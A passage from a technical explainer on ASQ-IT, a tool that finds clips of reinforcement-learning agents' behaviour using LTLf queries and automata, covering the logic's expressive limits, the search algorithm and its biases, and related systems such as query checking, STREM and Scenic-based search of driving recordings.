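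Researchers in verification have developed logics that include such comparisons. *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, by Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues, uses a form of LTL whose atoms can be richer statements than yes-or-no labels. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) builds on LTLf to check arithmetic conditions while a system is still running. This is harder than searching recordings, because the verdict must also account for every way the sequence could continue. The episodes in a clip library have all ended, so the software could simply look up the numbers.

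### What LTLf cannot express

A third group of questions would remain out of reach even with perfect menus and predicates for everything. The best-known example is counting in cycles. LTLf can count up to any fixed number. For example,

`F(action-down ∧ XF(action-down ∧ XF action-down))`

is true if the frog hops down at least three times. But no LTLf formula is true of exactly those clips, of whatever length, in which the frog hops down an even number of times. De Giacomo and Vardi give the simpler example of a sequence with an even number of frames.

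LTLf cannot express "an even number of frames" because it has the same expressive power as first-order logic on finite sequences. First-order logic can refer to individual frames, as in "there is a frame with a car ahead, and in every earlier frame the agent is in lane 1", but not to arbitrary sets of frames, which "even" requires. With sets, one could define an even number of frames by saying that some set contains every second frame, starting with the first, and does not contain the last. Monadic second-order logic allows such sets and can express strictly more than first-order logic.

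Computer scientists also describe the limit in terms of regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors. LTLf corresponds to the *star-free* ones, which have no operator for repeating an arbitrary pattern any number of times. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) traces this equivalence to results from 1968 and 1971. Adding operators that refer to earlier frames doesn't let LTLf express any more. De Giacomo and colleagues found in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020) that a version of LTLf that refers only to the past can express exactly what the original can.

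De Giacomo and Vardi proposed a stronger logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which combines LTLf with regular expressions. In LDLf, `⟨(true; true)*⟩ lane-4` means that the agent is in lane 4 in at least one odd-numbered frame. The part in angle brackets starts at frame 1 and moves forward two frames at a time, as often as necessary. The extra power makes automated reasoning hardly any more difficult, since checking whether any sequence could satisfy a formula belongs to the same complexity class in both logics. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2021) argues that LDLf should be easy to learn because most computer scientists already know regular expressions, but that wouldn't help the laypeople for whom Amitai and colleagues designed their menus.

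For searching clips, the inability to count in cycles is a minor problem. Few users will care whether a frog hopped down an even number of times, and a short program could count the hops in each recording. ASQ-IT also limits the length of its clips, so a single formula could in principle list every possible case, but it would be absurdly long. With one predicate and 40 frames, it would list about half a trillion sequences of true and false that have an even number of trues.

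Frequencies matter more. A user might want clips in which the agent has a car ahead more than half the time. Neither LTLf nor LDLf can express this for clips of arbitrary length, because both logics correspond to machines with a fixed number of internal states, and such machines cannot keep a count that may grow without limit. A formula is true or false of a single clip, so it also cannot express a question about the whole library, such as how often the agent reaches lane 4 after starting in lane 1 behind a car. A user could answer that question by running one query for all such starts and another for those that led to lane 4, then dividing the second count by the first outside the logic.

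The same restriction rules out comparisons between episodes, such as finding the fastest crossing, which one pilot participant wanted. A developer looking for a fault might want two clips that begin with the same labels but end differently, since whatever else differs between them could explain the result. Logicians call such conditions on several traces *hyperproperties*. In *Inquisitive Team Semantics of LTL*, Bozzelli, Litak and colleagues (2025) evaluate formulas on sets of traces instead of single ones. One version of their logic is highly undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every question about it, but they also identify a useful part for which verification is possible.

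Those difficulties concern proofs about everything a system might do. A clip library is finite, so ordinary software can compare its episodes directly. A library of 3,000 episodes has about 4.5 million pairs, which a computer can handle. Participants in the second user study asked for a way to compare queries side by side, and a tool could offer that without any new logic.

The last limit is that recordings cannot show what would have happened otherwise, no matter how much computation is applied to them. De Giacomo and Vardi explain this with the conditions for an action. LTLf can express that whenever the frog hops onto a log, there was a log in front of it, but not that whenever there is a log in front of the frog, the frog could hop onto it. Formulas of this kind describe the sequences that occur, which do not include actions that were possible but not taken. The participant who wrote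 "The Frog can hop away from vehicles" could get clips in which the frog did hop away. If it sat still and a car hit it, the recording would not show whether it could have escaped, or whether it would have moved if the car had come from the other side.

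## How matching clips are found and chosen

ASQ-IT searches the recordings with automata, simple machines that read a sequence one item at a time and accept it if it fits a pattern. Here the pattern is the LTLf formula behind the user's query. The software reads the labels of a recording forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where it starts. This is fast, but it returns only some of the matching clips, and those tend to be very short.

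### From query to automaton

Take the query from the previous section in which the clip starts in lane 1 behind a car, "behind" changes, and the clip ends in lane 4. Its formula simplifies to

`lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ FG lane-4`

An automaton for this formula only has to keep track of how much of the query a clip has satisfied so far, and five stages are enough. (Textbooks call them the automaton's states, but they have nothing to do with the states of the simulator.)

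| Stage | Meaning | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No frame read yet | To Waiting if the frame has lane-1 and behind, otherwise to Failed |
| Waiting | The clip started correctly and has had a car ahead in every frame | Stays if there is a car ahead. Otherwise to Match in lane 4, or to Changed in any other lane |
| Changed | The car ahead has gone at some point, but the latest frame is not in lane 4 | To Match in lane 4, otherwise stays |
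| Match | The clip satisfies the whole query | Stays in lane 4, otherwise to Changed |
| Failed | The first frame was wrong | Stays |

The automaton accepts a clip if it is in the Match state after reading the last frame. De Giacomo and Vardi proved that every LTLf formula has an automaton of this kind.

This automaton can check whether a given clip matches, but it can't find matches within a recording, because they rarely begin at the first frame. The software therefore builds a second automaton for `Fφ` ("eventually φ"), where φ is the query's formula. It accepts a recording as soon as some stretch ending at the current step satisfies φ. For this query, the two automata differ in one transition. After an unsuitable frame, the second stays in Start instead of moving to Failed, so a match can still begin at a later frame.

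### The search, step by step

Amitai and colleagues search each recording as follows:

1. Feed the label sets to the automaton for `Fφ` until it accepts. The step at which it accepts is the end of the clip.
2. Run the automaton for φ backwards from that step until it reaches Start. The step at which it does so is the beginning of the clip.
3. Save the clip, then go back to the first part of the search at the step after the clip's end.

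To run an automaton backwards, the software starts from the accepting stages and follows every move in reverse. The same frame can lead to one stage from several others. For example, a frame in lane 4 with no car ahead leads to Match from Waiting, from Changed and from Match itself. The software therefore keeps the set of all stages from which the frames between the current step and the end of the clip would lead to Match.

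The table shows both passes over the ten-step trace. The forward column runs from top to bottom and the backward column from bottom to top.

| Step | Label set | Forward: stage after this step | Backward: stages that lead to Match from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {lane-1} | Start | |
| 2 | {lane-1, behind} | Waiting | |
| 3 | {lane-1, behind} | Waiting | Start, Waiting, Changed, Match |
| 4 | {lane-2, behind} | Waiting | Waiting, Changed, Match |
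| 5 | {lane-2} | Changed | Waiting, Changed, Match |
| 6 | {lane-3} | Changed | Waiting, Changed, Match |
| 7 | {lane-4} | Match | Waiting, Changed, Match |

The forward pass accepts at step 7, so the clip ends there. The backward pass reads steps 7, 6, 5 and 4 without reaching Start, because none of them could be the first frame of a match. At step 3 the agent is in lane 1 behind a car, so Start enters the set and the pass stops. The clip runs from step 3 to step 7.

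The search then resumes at step 8. The agent never returns to lane 1 in the remaining three steps, so the search finds no more clips.

The pseudocode in the latest version of the paper gives a different answer because of an off-by-one error. Its forward loop reads a step and adds one to the step counter before checking whether the automaton has accepted. The next line records the counter as the end of the clip, which gives step 8 instead of step 7. The backward loop has the same error in the other direction and records step 2 instead of step 3.

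In this example, the result, steps 2 to 8, also happens to match the query. With lane 3 as the end condition, the slip would make the search fail. The forward pass would accept at step 6, but the backward pass would start at step 7, where the agent is in lane 4. No match can end there, so the set of stages would be empty and the pass would run past the beginning of the recording without finding a start. Recording each position before changing the counter fixes this. In their 2023 preprint, Amitai and colleagues give the correct positions when they describe the search in words, so the mistake is probably in the printed version and not in the software. The printed loop also lacks an instruction to stop at the end of a recording that contains no match.

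### Why long recordings are cheap and long formulas can be expensive

The forward pass reads each step once. A backward pass never goes back further than the point where the forward pass last resumed, because the match lies entirely after that point. The search therefore reads each step at most twice, however many clips the recording contains, and search time grows in proportion to the recording's length.

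Checking every possible clip separately would be much slower. A Highway episode of 40 steps contains 820 possible clips. Checking each one from beginning to end would take 11,480 readings of a label set, while the two passes need at most 80.

In the worst case, the number of stages in the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. A *nondeterministic* automaton, which may have several possible moves for the same frame, needs up to exponentially many stages, as *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) explains. Turning it into a *deterministic* one, with a single move for each frame, can require a stage for every set of the original stages, which adds the second exponential.

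The worst-case bound is a poor guide to how many stages a menu query needs. The formula above has ten subformulas, counting itself. For a formula of that size, *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general upper bound of 2 to the power of 2¹⁰, a number with 309 digits, but the formula needed only five stages. The menus also limit the length of a formula, so a user can't accidentally create a query with an enormous number of stages. That risk would be greater if a developer let people chain dozens of conditions. The software could then keep the nondeterministic automaton and track a set of stages in the forward pass, as it already does in the backward pass.

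Amitai and colleagues timed the three parts of answering a query and averaged the results over ten queries of varying complexity:

| Part | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Building the automata | 1.155 seconds |
| Searching the recordings | 0.191 seconds |
| Making the videos | 0.391 seconds |

The paper calls the search time negligible compared with the rest of the process. The search takes about 11% of the 1.7-second total, which is short enough for a user not to mind. But the paper doesn't report the size of the library searched, and the search is the only part that takes longer as the library grows. With a library ten times as large, the search would take about 1.9 seconds and become the slowest part.

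The time to build an automaton doesn't depend on the recordings, so a developer could build them in advance. At 1.155 seconds each, all 30,000 Highway queries would take less than ten hours. The 10.9 billion Frogger queries would take about 400 years, so it would make more sense to build and store each of those automata the first time somebody needs it.

### Newer tools for building automata

Amitai and colleagues built their automata with two existing programs, LTLf2DFA and MONA. LTLf2DFA translates the temporal formula into ordinary logic about positions in a sequence, and MONA turns that into an automaton.

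MONA also deals with a second explosion, in the number of possible label sets. Duret-Lutz and colleagues point out that this one happens every time, not just in the worst case. With 30 predicates there are more than a billion label sets, and a plain table of moves would need a column for each. MONA instead stores the moves as decision diagrams, which test one predicate at a time and share any identical parts. From Waiting, for example, the diagram first tests behind. If it is true, the automaton stays in Waiting whatever the other predicates are. If it is false, the diagram tests lane-4, and the result determines the move.

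Later tools split a formula into parts, build a small automaton for each, and simplify these automata before combining them. Lisa splits a formula where "and" joins its main parts, and Lydia splits it at every operator. *DAG Based Compositional Approaches for LTLf to DFA Conversions* (2024) reports that both often succeed with large formulas despite the double-exponential worst case.

In 2025, Duret-Lutz and colleagues released ltlf2dfa, a tool in the free software package Spot that doesn't translate the query into ordinary logic first. Its name is nearly the same as the older tool's. It labels each stage with a formula for what the rest of the sequence still has to satisfy. After a first frame in lane 1 behind a car, the query above leaves `F ¬behind ∧ FG lane-4`. Once the car ahead has gone, only `FG lane-4` remains. The tool computes all the possible next formulas at once and stores the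 moves in shared diagrams like MONA's. Spot's documentation page, *ltlf2dfa*, includes an example formula with three nested "untils" and four predicates. Its automaton has only three stages, not counting those that accept or reject everything.

It is hard to tell how much ASQ-IT would gain from this. Duret-Lutz and colleagues found their method faster than seven other tools, but they tested a different task, which was deciding whether some controller can guarantee that a formula comes true whatever its surroundings do. Building the automaton is usually the slowest part of that task, so the result is encouraging. But ASQ-IT's formulas are small, so much of the 1.155 seconds may be spent starting the programs and passing files between them, which a better algorithm wouldn't speed up.

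### Earliest end, latest start

The forward pass stops at the first step where any match ends, and the backward pass stops at the last step from which a match could have started. Each clip is therefore the shortest match that ends at its final step.

The search returns only one of the six matches in the ten-step trace, the clip from step 3 to step 7. The user doesn't see step 2, where the other car pulls in ahead of the agent, although a clip from step 2 to step 7 would match equally well. She also doesn't see steps 8 to 10, where the agent leaves lane 4 and comes back.

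These cuts are systematic, so they can mislead. If the user specifies only that clips start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, every clip would run from the agent's last frame in lane 1, the latest possible start, to its first frame in lane 4, the earliest possible end. An agent that waited 20 seconds in lane 1 for a gap would look the same as one that left at once, and an agent that crashed a second after reaching lane 4 would seem to have arrived safely.

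The search resumes after the end of each clip, so it also skips any match that overlaps one it has already returned. This keeps a user who asked for four clips from getting four versions of the same lane change. Ending each clip as early as possible also leaves the most recording to search for the next one, so no other method could get more non-overlapping clips from the same recording. However, the search can also miss a separate event. If an agent loses the car ahead, falls in behind another and loses that one too, the clip that shows only the second loss may overlap the first clip and never appear.

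A developer could restore the context by playing a few extra seconds before and after each match. HIGHLIGHTS similarly includes the states around an important one. The interface would need to mark the extra frames, because they don't have to satisfy the query and a user might otherwise think the search results were wrong.

### Minimum and maximum lengths

The software sets a minimum and maximum clip length. Amitai and colleagues explain that the maximum is there because some long clips had the right start and end but contained so much other behaviour that they didn't reflect what the user meant. They don't give values for either limit or say how the limits affect the search.

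The lower limit matters more than the paper's explanation suggests. If a user specifies only how the clip starts, a single frame can satisfy the formula, and the published algorithm would return clips one frame long. Yet one participant in the second user study set only a start condition, lane 3 and below another car, and watched eight videos without complaint. The software must therefore include a step missing from the published algorithm, such as extending short matches or looking for longer ones.

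The details could change which clips a user sees. Suppose the minimum clip length is six frames and the software applies it after the search. The search returns steps 3 to 7, which is five frames, so the software discards the clip and the user gets nothing from this recording, even though the other five matches were long enough.

One remedy is to let the backward pass continue until the clip is long enough, which would return steps 2 to 7. Another is to add `XXXXX True` to the query's formula, which requires the clip to have at least six frames. The search then finds steps 2 to 7 without any change to the algorithm.

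The upper limit on clip length is less of a problem because the search returns the shortest match for each end. If that clip is too long, every other match with the same end is too long as well. The software could still miss a shorter match if it discarded the clip and resumed after its end, because the shorter match might begin inside the discarded clip and finish later.

Participants in both user studies asked for control over video length. A length setting would let them see more of the lead-up, but only if the software applied it during the search.

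### Which matches appear on screen

In the second user study, the software answered each query with up to four videos chosen at random from all the matches. Users could load more if there were any. People in the comparison group, who used HIGHLIGHTS, got 40 videos in a fixed order of importance and moved through them one at a time.

With a random draw, no formula decides which matches are worth seeing. Importance scores would favour dramatic moments, and showing the matches in recorded order would favour whichever episodes came first. However, the draw is representative only of the clips the search returned, with their early ends and late starts. It also seems to select among clips rather than episodes. If one episode of constant weaving contributes ten matches and ten calmer episodes contribute one each, about half the clips on screen will come from the weaving episode. The software could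 avoid this by first drawing an episode and then a clip from it.

Because the clips are chosen at random, two people who enter the same query may see different videos and form different impressions. A behaviour that occurs in a tenth of the matches has a 34% chance of appearing among four clips and a 72% chance of appearing among 12. In the last task of the study, the eight ASQ-IT users made 51 queries and watched 240 videos, or about five per query, so they seldom went far beyond the first four. Showing a line such as "4 of 212 matches" would at least let users know how many matches they had not seen.

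### When a query returns nothing

One of the eight users made eight queries in that task and watched only 16 videos. Unless this person skipped some, several of the queries must have returned fewer than four clips, and perhaps none. An empty result can mean at least three things:

- The agent never behaves that way.
- The agent sometimes does, but not in any recorded episode.
- A recorded episode contains the behaviour, but the software filtered it out, for example because the clip was too short.

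The result is also empty if the query contradicts itself, as some menu combinations do. The contradiction would not show up in the automaton alone, because the logic allows lane-1 and lane-2 to both be true. The developer would have to add the rule that a car is in only one lane at a time. The software could then detect an impossible query before searching and warn the user.

The system shows only videos that satisfy the query, so users can easily overlook failed attempts. The participant who started with lane 3 and below later added lane 1 as the end condition, hoping to challenge the agent and perhaps see it crash on the way, and the experimenter had to explain this restriction. To see failures, the user has to ask for them directly or leave the end condition open.

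Leaving the end open also helps to explain an empty result. Suppose no clip starts in lane 3 below another car and ends in lane 1. If the start condition alone returns hundreds of clips, the agent was often in that position but never reached lane 1 afterwards in the recordings, which is evidence about how it drives. If the start condition also returns nothing, the recordings contain no such position, so the empty result is not evidence about what the agent would do there. Searching again without the length limits would show whether they caused the empty result.

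No query can separate the first two explanations, because both leave the library without a single example. Only further recording could help.

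## Other query systems: questions about a policy and searches of driving data

ASQ-IT answers a query with clips, and the user has to work out what the clips have in common. Several other systems automate that step. The user names a behaviour, and the software returns the condition under which it occurs. A separate group of tools searches recordings of real traffic, where most of the drivers are people and there is no policy to run.

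### Asking a robot when it acts

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system for people who work alongside robots. Such people may be unable to read a robot's control code, and if the controller is a trained network, reading the code would not tell them much anyway. They can instead complete one of three questions:

- "When do you …?" takes an action and returns the conditions under which the robot performs it.
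- "What will you do when …?" takes a condition and returns the robot's actions.
- "Why didn't you …?" takes an action that the robot failed to perform and returns the condition that was missing.

The system uses predicates, as ASQ-IT does, but pairs each predicate and each action with an English phrase. It answers a "when" question in three steps:

1. Find the states in which the robot performs the action.
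2. Reduce their label sets to a short Boolean formula, which contains only "and", "or" and "not".
3. Put the matching phrases into a sentence template.

The reduction uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas. Here is an invented example from Highway. Suppose there are three predicates, close (a car less than 15 metres ahead), fast and lane-1, and the agent brakes in three of the eight possible label sets:

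| close | fast | lane-1 |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | False |
| True | True | True |
| True | False | True |

The first two rows differ only in lane-1, so lane-1 makes no difference there, and the algorithm merges them into `close ∧ fast`. The last two rows differ only in fast, so they merge into `close ∧ lane-1`. No further merging is possible, and the result is

`(close ∧ fast) ∨ (close ∧ lane-1)`

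where ∨ means "or". The template then produces something like "I brake when a car is close ahead and I am driving fast, or when a car is close ahead and I am in lane 1."

For a "why didn't you" question, the system compares the robot's current state with states in which it does perform the action, and reports the difference. When someone asks an inspection robot in the paper why it didn't inspect a part, it answers that the stock feed signal is off. A worker who can see parts arriving would then know to check the signal. Hayes and Shah present the system partly as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults, and this example shows how it could help them, although a difference in labels may not be what caused the robot not to act.

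The system has to observe the controller's states and actions, but the controller can be a set of hand-written rules, a table of learned values or a neural network. Its main advantage over start-and-end menus is that the user doesn't need to guess beforehand what affects the controller's behaviour. With ASQ-IT, she would have to suspect that distance matters before asking for clips with a car close ahead.

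The predicates limit how accurate the answer can be. If the agent brakes only when it is gaining on the car ahead and no predicate describes speed, no formula can express the rule. Software could detect this, because the same set of labels would appear in both braking and non-braking states, and warn the user that a predicate is missing.

### Filling the hole in a formula

The three question forms concern single moments. In *query checking*, the user can ask for an unknown condition within a pattern over time. She writes a temporal formula with a hole in it, and the software works out what could fill the hole. To find out what comes just before a failure, she might enter

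`G(? → X fail)`

which means "always, if ? is true, there is a failure in the next frame". Chan developed the method in the early 2000s for models that list every state of a system and every possible move between states. Huang and Cleaveland (2020), in *Temporal-Logic Query Checking over Finite Data Streams*, adapted it to finite recordings such as server logs. The user therefore needs labelled recordings but no model, simulator or policy.

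A solution is a condition on a single frame that makes the whole formula true of every recording. The ten-step Highway trace contains no failures, but it can illustrate the similar query `G(? → X behind)`, which looks for situations that always come just before a frame with a car ahead:

| Label set | Steps | Car ahead in the next frame? | Can it fill the hole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {lane-1} | 1 | Yes | Yes |
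| {lane-1, behind} | 2, 3 | Yes, both times | Yes |
| {lane-2, behind} | 4 | No | No |
| {lane-2} | 5 | No | No |
| {lane-3} | 6, 9 | No, both times | No |
| {lane-3, behind} | None | The situation never occurs | Yes |
| {lane-4} | 7, 10 | Yes after step 7, but there is no frame after step 10 | No |
| {lane-4, behind} | 8 | No | No |

The most general solution is `lane-1 ∨ (lane-3 ∧ behind)`. It includes `lane-3 ∧ behind` only because the agent never has a car ahead in lane 3, which makes the "if … then" statement true by default. Software for ordinary users should probably leave such cases out. The end of the recording also affects the result. In LTLf, `¬X ¬behind` differs from `X behind` only in the last frame, where `¬X ¬behind` is true because there is no next frame. If the user wrote `¬X ¬behind` instead, `{lane-4}` would also fill the hole.

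The remaining solution, lane-1, is presumably a coincidence. Nothing about lane 1 makes other cars pull in ahead, and a second recording would probably contain a counterexample. Adding recordings removes coincidences, but it also removes useful answers, because a condition has to hold without exception. If an agent crashes 95 times out of 100 when it enters lane 2 beside another car, query checking won't return that condition. A developer who wanted it would need a version that allows some exceptions.

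There are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ different conditions on n predicates, or about 4.3 billion for five, so trying every one is infeasible when there are many predicates. Huang and Cleaveland instead turn the formula into an automaton with the hole still in it, then use the automaton to solve for the hole. They tested a working version only in a pilot study.

The condition that leads to a failure may span more than one frame. For example, the agent might fail only after losing the car ahead twice. *Trigger querying* handles such conditions by returning sequences of events. In *What Triggers a Behavior?*, Kupferman and Lustig define it as finding all the scenarios after which a given behaviour is certain to follow. A trigger in this sense is always followed by the behaviour but need not cause it. A user might enter "the error signal eventually comes on" and get back every sequence of events after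 which this is certain to happen.

Guy Avni, who later helped to develop ASQ-IT, also worked on this problem. In *An abstraction-refinement framework for trigger querying*, Avni and Kupferman (2011) point out that the method's main weakness is that the answer grows in proportion to the system's size. The method also requires a model of the system, because recordings can't establish what is certain to follow. For a driving agent, the model would have to cover the network and the traffic, so even if someone could build it, the answer would be far too long to read.

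### Asking whether agents could do tasks in a different order

If ASQ-IT returns no results, the agent may never behave in the requested way, or it may just not have done so during recording. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) address this by running the policy again from the places where the requested behaviour seems most likely to appear.

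Their system is for teams of agents. In one example, three rescue robots have to fight a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. The user first sees a plan the robots follow: robots II and III fight the fire, I and II remove the obstacle, and I and III rescue the victim. She can then ask why they don't follow a different plan, such as removing the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. Her query is an ordered list of tasks with the robots that should do each one. Any task she leaves out can happen at any time.

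The system builds a simplified model of the team's behaviour from sample runs. A state in the model records only which robots have completed which tasks, and the system detects a completed task from the reward that the robots receive for it. The moves between states have probabilities, which the system estimates by counting. It then turns the query into a formula of the form

`P>0 [F(task 1 ∧ F task 2)]`

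which means that there is some chance of task 1 happening and task 2 happening afterwards. *Probabilistic model checking*, an exhaustive search of such a model, determines whether the formula is true. If it is, the system answers that the plan is feasible under the policy.

If the formula is false, the system looks for states in which the robots have completed as much of the requested list as possible. Among equally promising states, it chooses those with the fewest samples. It restarts the policy from these states, adds the new runs to the model and checks the formula again. This requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state.

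If the plan still fails, the system explains why. Suppose the user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then robot I to rescue the victim alone, and then robots II and III to fight the fire. The system starts with the first task that fails, removing the obstacle, and collects the sampled states in which some robots completed it. Quine–McCluskey reduces what these states have in common to a short formula, and a template turns the formula into a one-sentence explanation that the robots must fight the fire first. The system corrects the order and checks the new plan. It finds that robot I needs robot III's help with the victim and corrects that too. The plan now works, so the system stops and gives the user both reasons.

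Both reasons come from the robots' own behaviour. If the team could have removed the obstacle at any time but had merely learned to fight the fire first, the samples would be the same and the explanation would still contain the word "must".

Boggess and colleagues claim that a "yes" is always correct, but this seems to need an extra assumption, because the model doesn't record the order of completed tasks or where the robots are. In one run, the robots might fight the fire, remove the obstacle and then get stuck. In another, they might remove the obstacle first, then fight the fire and rescue the victim. Both runs would pass through the same model state, in which the fire and obstacle tasks are done. The model would therefore contain the path "fire, obstacle, victim", although the robots never followed it and perhaps never could.

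A "no" is even less certain, as Boggess and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, the system made only ten extra runs of up to 50 steps, so more sampling might change the answer. A "no" is still better evidence than an empty search of a fixed library, because the extra runs start where the requested behaviour is most likely to occur.

The simplified model keeps the computation manageable. With nine agents and five tasks, the model could have 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) states, but the policy reached only 132. Most queries took seconds, but infeasible ones took between 2.2 and 126.8 seconds, so a user might have to wait two minutes for an explanation. The paper nonetheless describes all its queries as taking seconds.

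In a user study, 88 people saw the robots' plan, an alternative plan and an explanation of why the alternative was infeasible. They then judged whether a third plan was feasible. People given the new explanations answered an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly, compared with 0.6 for those given explanations from an adapted version of an earlier method. The earlier method reports only the first problem with a plan and can miss the need for robots to cooperate. If each question had only two possible answers, guessing would have produced an average score of 2, so the older explanations seem to have misled people, which would account for part of the gap.

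Participants also rated the new explanations higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and helping them answer the questions. The differences were not statistically clear for completeness or for judging the robots' reliability and trustworthiness. The researchers had prepared all the queries in advance, so the study tested whether people could use the explanations but not whether they could ask useful questions.

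### Checking a rule at a chosen moment

*Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for users who already have a recording and want to know how far the agent had got with a task at a certain point. The user enters rules in LTLf and a time step, and the system reports whether each rule and each of its parts is active, satisfied, inactive or violated at that step.

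They tried it on a 3,400-step recording of an agent playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to make tools. Each query took 2.45 seconds on average. One rule was that the agent has no stone pickaxe until it has both cobblestone and a stick. At step 600, this rule was active, and its parts showed that the agent had a stick but still needed cobblestone. A start-and-end query could find the moment when the agent got the pickaxe, but it could not list what was missing beforehand.

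The same method can track an agent's progress during training. In a simple treasure hunt, the agent had to collect a key and then open a door. After 20 rounds of training, it reached the key in most of 25 runs but opened the door in only one. After 40 rounds, it opened the door in 11. The method needs complete recordings because the status of a rule can depend on what happens later. Brindise and colleagues have not yet tested whether it helps users.

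### Searching what a car's sensors recorded

Developers of self-driving cars have large collections of sensor recordings in which people or software have marked the cars, pedestrians and other objects. They search these recordings for difficult situations to use in training or testing the software that interprets the sensor data. At Toyota, Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues built STREM, a tool for these searches (*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions*, 2024). STREM needs only the marked objects, not a policy or a simulator.

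The user types a *spatial regular expression*. Each part describes what must be true in a frame, and symbols like those in text search say how many frames it must last. Here is one of the paper's queries in simplified notation:

`[pedestrian overlaps car]{1,} [pedestrian, no overlap with car]{1,} [pedestrian overlaps car]{1,}`

The symbol `{1,}` means "for one or more frames". The query is meant to find a pedestrian who is hidden by a car, comes into view and disappears again. The tool returned 336 matching stretches from a public collection with more than 300,000 images. Another query, for pedestrians who overlap with cyclists, returned 62. Anderson and colleagues wanted these examples because software may confuse the two.

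An overlap doesn't prove that the pedestrian is hidden, because STREM compares rectangles drawn around the objects in the image, and these also overlap when the pedestrian is standing in front of the car. STREM also can't follow an object from one frame to the next. Anderson and colleagues note that the pedestrian at the end of a match may therefore be a different person from the one at the beginning, and they recommend checking the results with another method.

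Spatial regular expressions can express much that ASQ-IT's menus cannot. They can have any number of stages, so they could describe an agent that crosses the road from lane 1 to lane 4, returns and crosses again. They can also specify durations, as in a query that finds cyclists who stay within a metre of the car's front left side for 300 frames, or five seconds. The user chooses the distance, whereas with ASQ-IT an expert would have to fix it in a predicate beforehand. Regular expressions can also repeat a two-frame pattern any number of times, so they can require an even number of frames, which LTLf cannot do.

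ASQ-IT returns the shortest match for each end point, while STREM starts at the earliest possible frame and returns the longest match from there. In the ten-step trace, suppose a user searches for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind a car, stops being behind it and ends in lane 4. ASQ-IT returns steps 3 to 7, and STREM's rule would return steps 2 to 10. The longer clip would also show the car pulling in ahead at the start and the agent's extra lane changes at the end, but a long match may include a lot of unrelated driving.

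The search is fast enough to run while a car is driving. In one test, it found more than 20,000 matches in less than 0.3 seconds. For live use, the tool works backwards from each new frame and reports the longest match that ends there.

### Searching with a scenario program

STREM describes what is visible in each frame, but a developer may care more about how drivers react to each other. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) let users search recordings with programs in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenarios to a simulator. They want to check whether failures in simulation also happen in reality. A developer whose simulated car fails in a scenario can use the same program to find real recordings of that scenario, then test the car's software on them. If the search finds nothing, her recordings don't cover the scenario.

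One program describes a car that changes lane to avoid a stationary car. The moving car, called ego, follows its lane by default. It changes lane when its distance to the other car falls below a threshold, which the program picks at random between 1 and 15 metres. To match a recording to this program, the software proceeds as follows:

1. Turn each role's behaviour into a state machine similar to an automaton.
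2. Decide which recorded car plays which role.
3. Check that the opening frame fits the program.
4. Go through the recording step by step and check that each car does something its machine allows.
5. If the check fails, try another starting point or another assignment of roles.

The paper illustrates this with a recording of two cars. Car 1 never moves, so it can't be ego, which must be either following its lane or changing lane. That leaves Car 2:

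| Step | Distance | What Car 2 does | What the program allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | Follows its lane | Following |
| 1 | 14 m | Follows its lane | Following or changing lane |
| 2 | 10 m | Changes lane | Following or changing lane |
| 3 | 6.0 m | Changes lane | Following or changing lane |
| 4 | 1.4 m | Follows its lane | Following or changing lane |

At 20 metres, the distance is above every possible threshold, so ego has to stay in its lane. Between 1 and 15 metres, either action is possible because the threshold is unknown. Car 2's action is on the list at every step, so the recording matches.

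The table also shows a drawback of the program, which would also match a car that followed its lane at all five steps. The program allows ego to change lane but doesn't require it, whereas an ASQ-IT query requires the change if its end condition specifies a different lane. Replacing the random threshold with a fixed 10 metres would force ego to react at that distance, but would exclude a driver who reacted at 11.

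Kim and colleagues compared their method with two *vision-language models*, which accept images as well as text. They used 20 short videos from a public collection of real driving, five for each of four scenarios. The table gives the number of correct answers:

| Scenario | Scenic query | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes lane to avoid a stationary car | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Waits for an oncoming car, then turns left | 3 | 3 | 1 |
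| Passes a pedestrian walking in its lane | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Yields to another car, then turns right | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Total out of 20 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Mean time | 0.06 s | 41.19 s | 6.33 s |

The lead of four videos over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance in such a small test. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones. The models also had a harder task, because they had to interpret the video and identify the car or pedestrian in each role, and an answer counted only if both parts were right. The Scenic query started from labels that contained every object's position and behaviour, and its 0.06 seconds don't include the time it took to produce them. For a collection that already has labels, the speed is still an advantage, because a developer could search thousands of recordings in minutes.

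Kim and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly decides whether a recording's labels match a program, but it got four videos wrong. They trace the errors to the labels, which another model had produced by classifying the cars' behaviour. In one case, the labels switched from a left turn to a right turn, though the car only turned left.

Assigning roles is the other practical limit. Search time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects in the program. With eight objects there can be 40,320 assignments to try, and the search hit its ten-second time limit. ASQ-IT avoids this problem because its queries concern one agent, whose identity is always known.

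### The systems compared

The table compares these systems with ASQ-IT. The last column gives what each one can express that start-and-end menus cannot.

| System | What the user enters | What comes back | What it needs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
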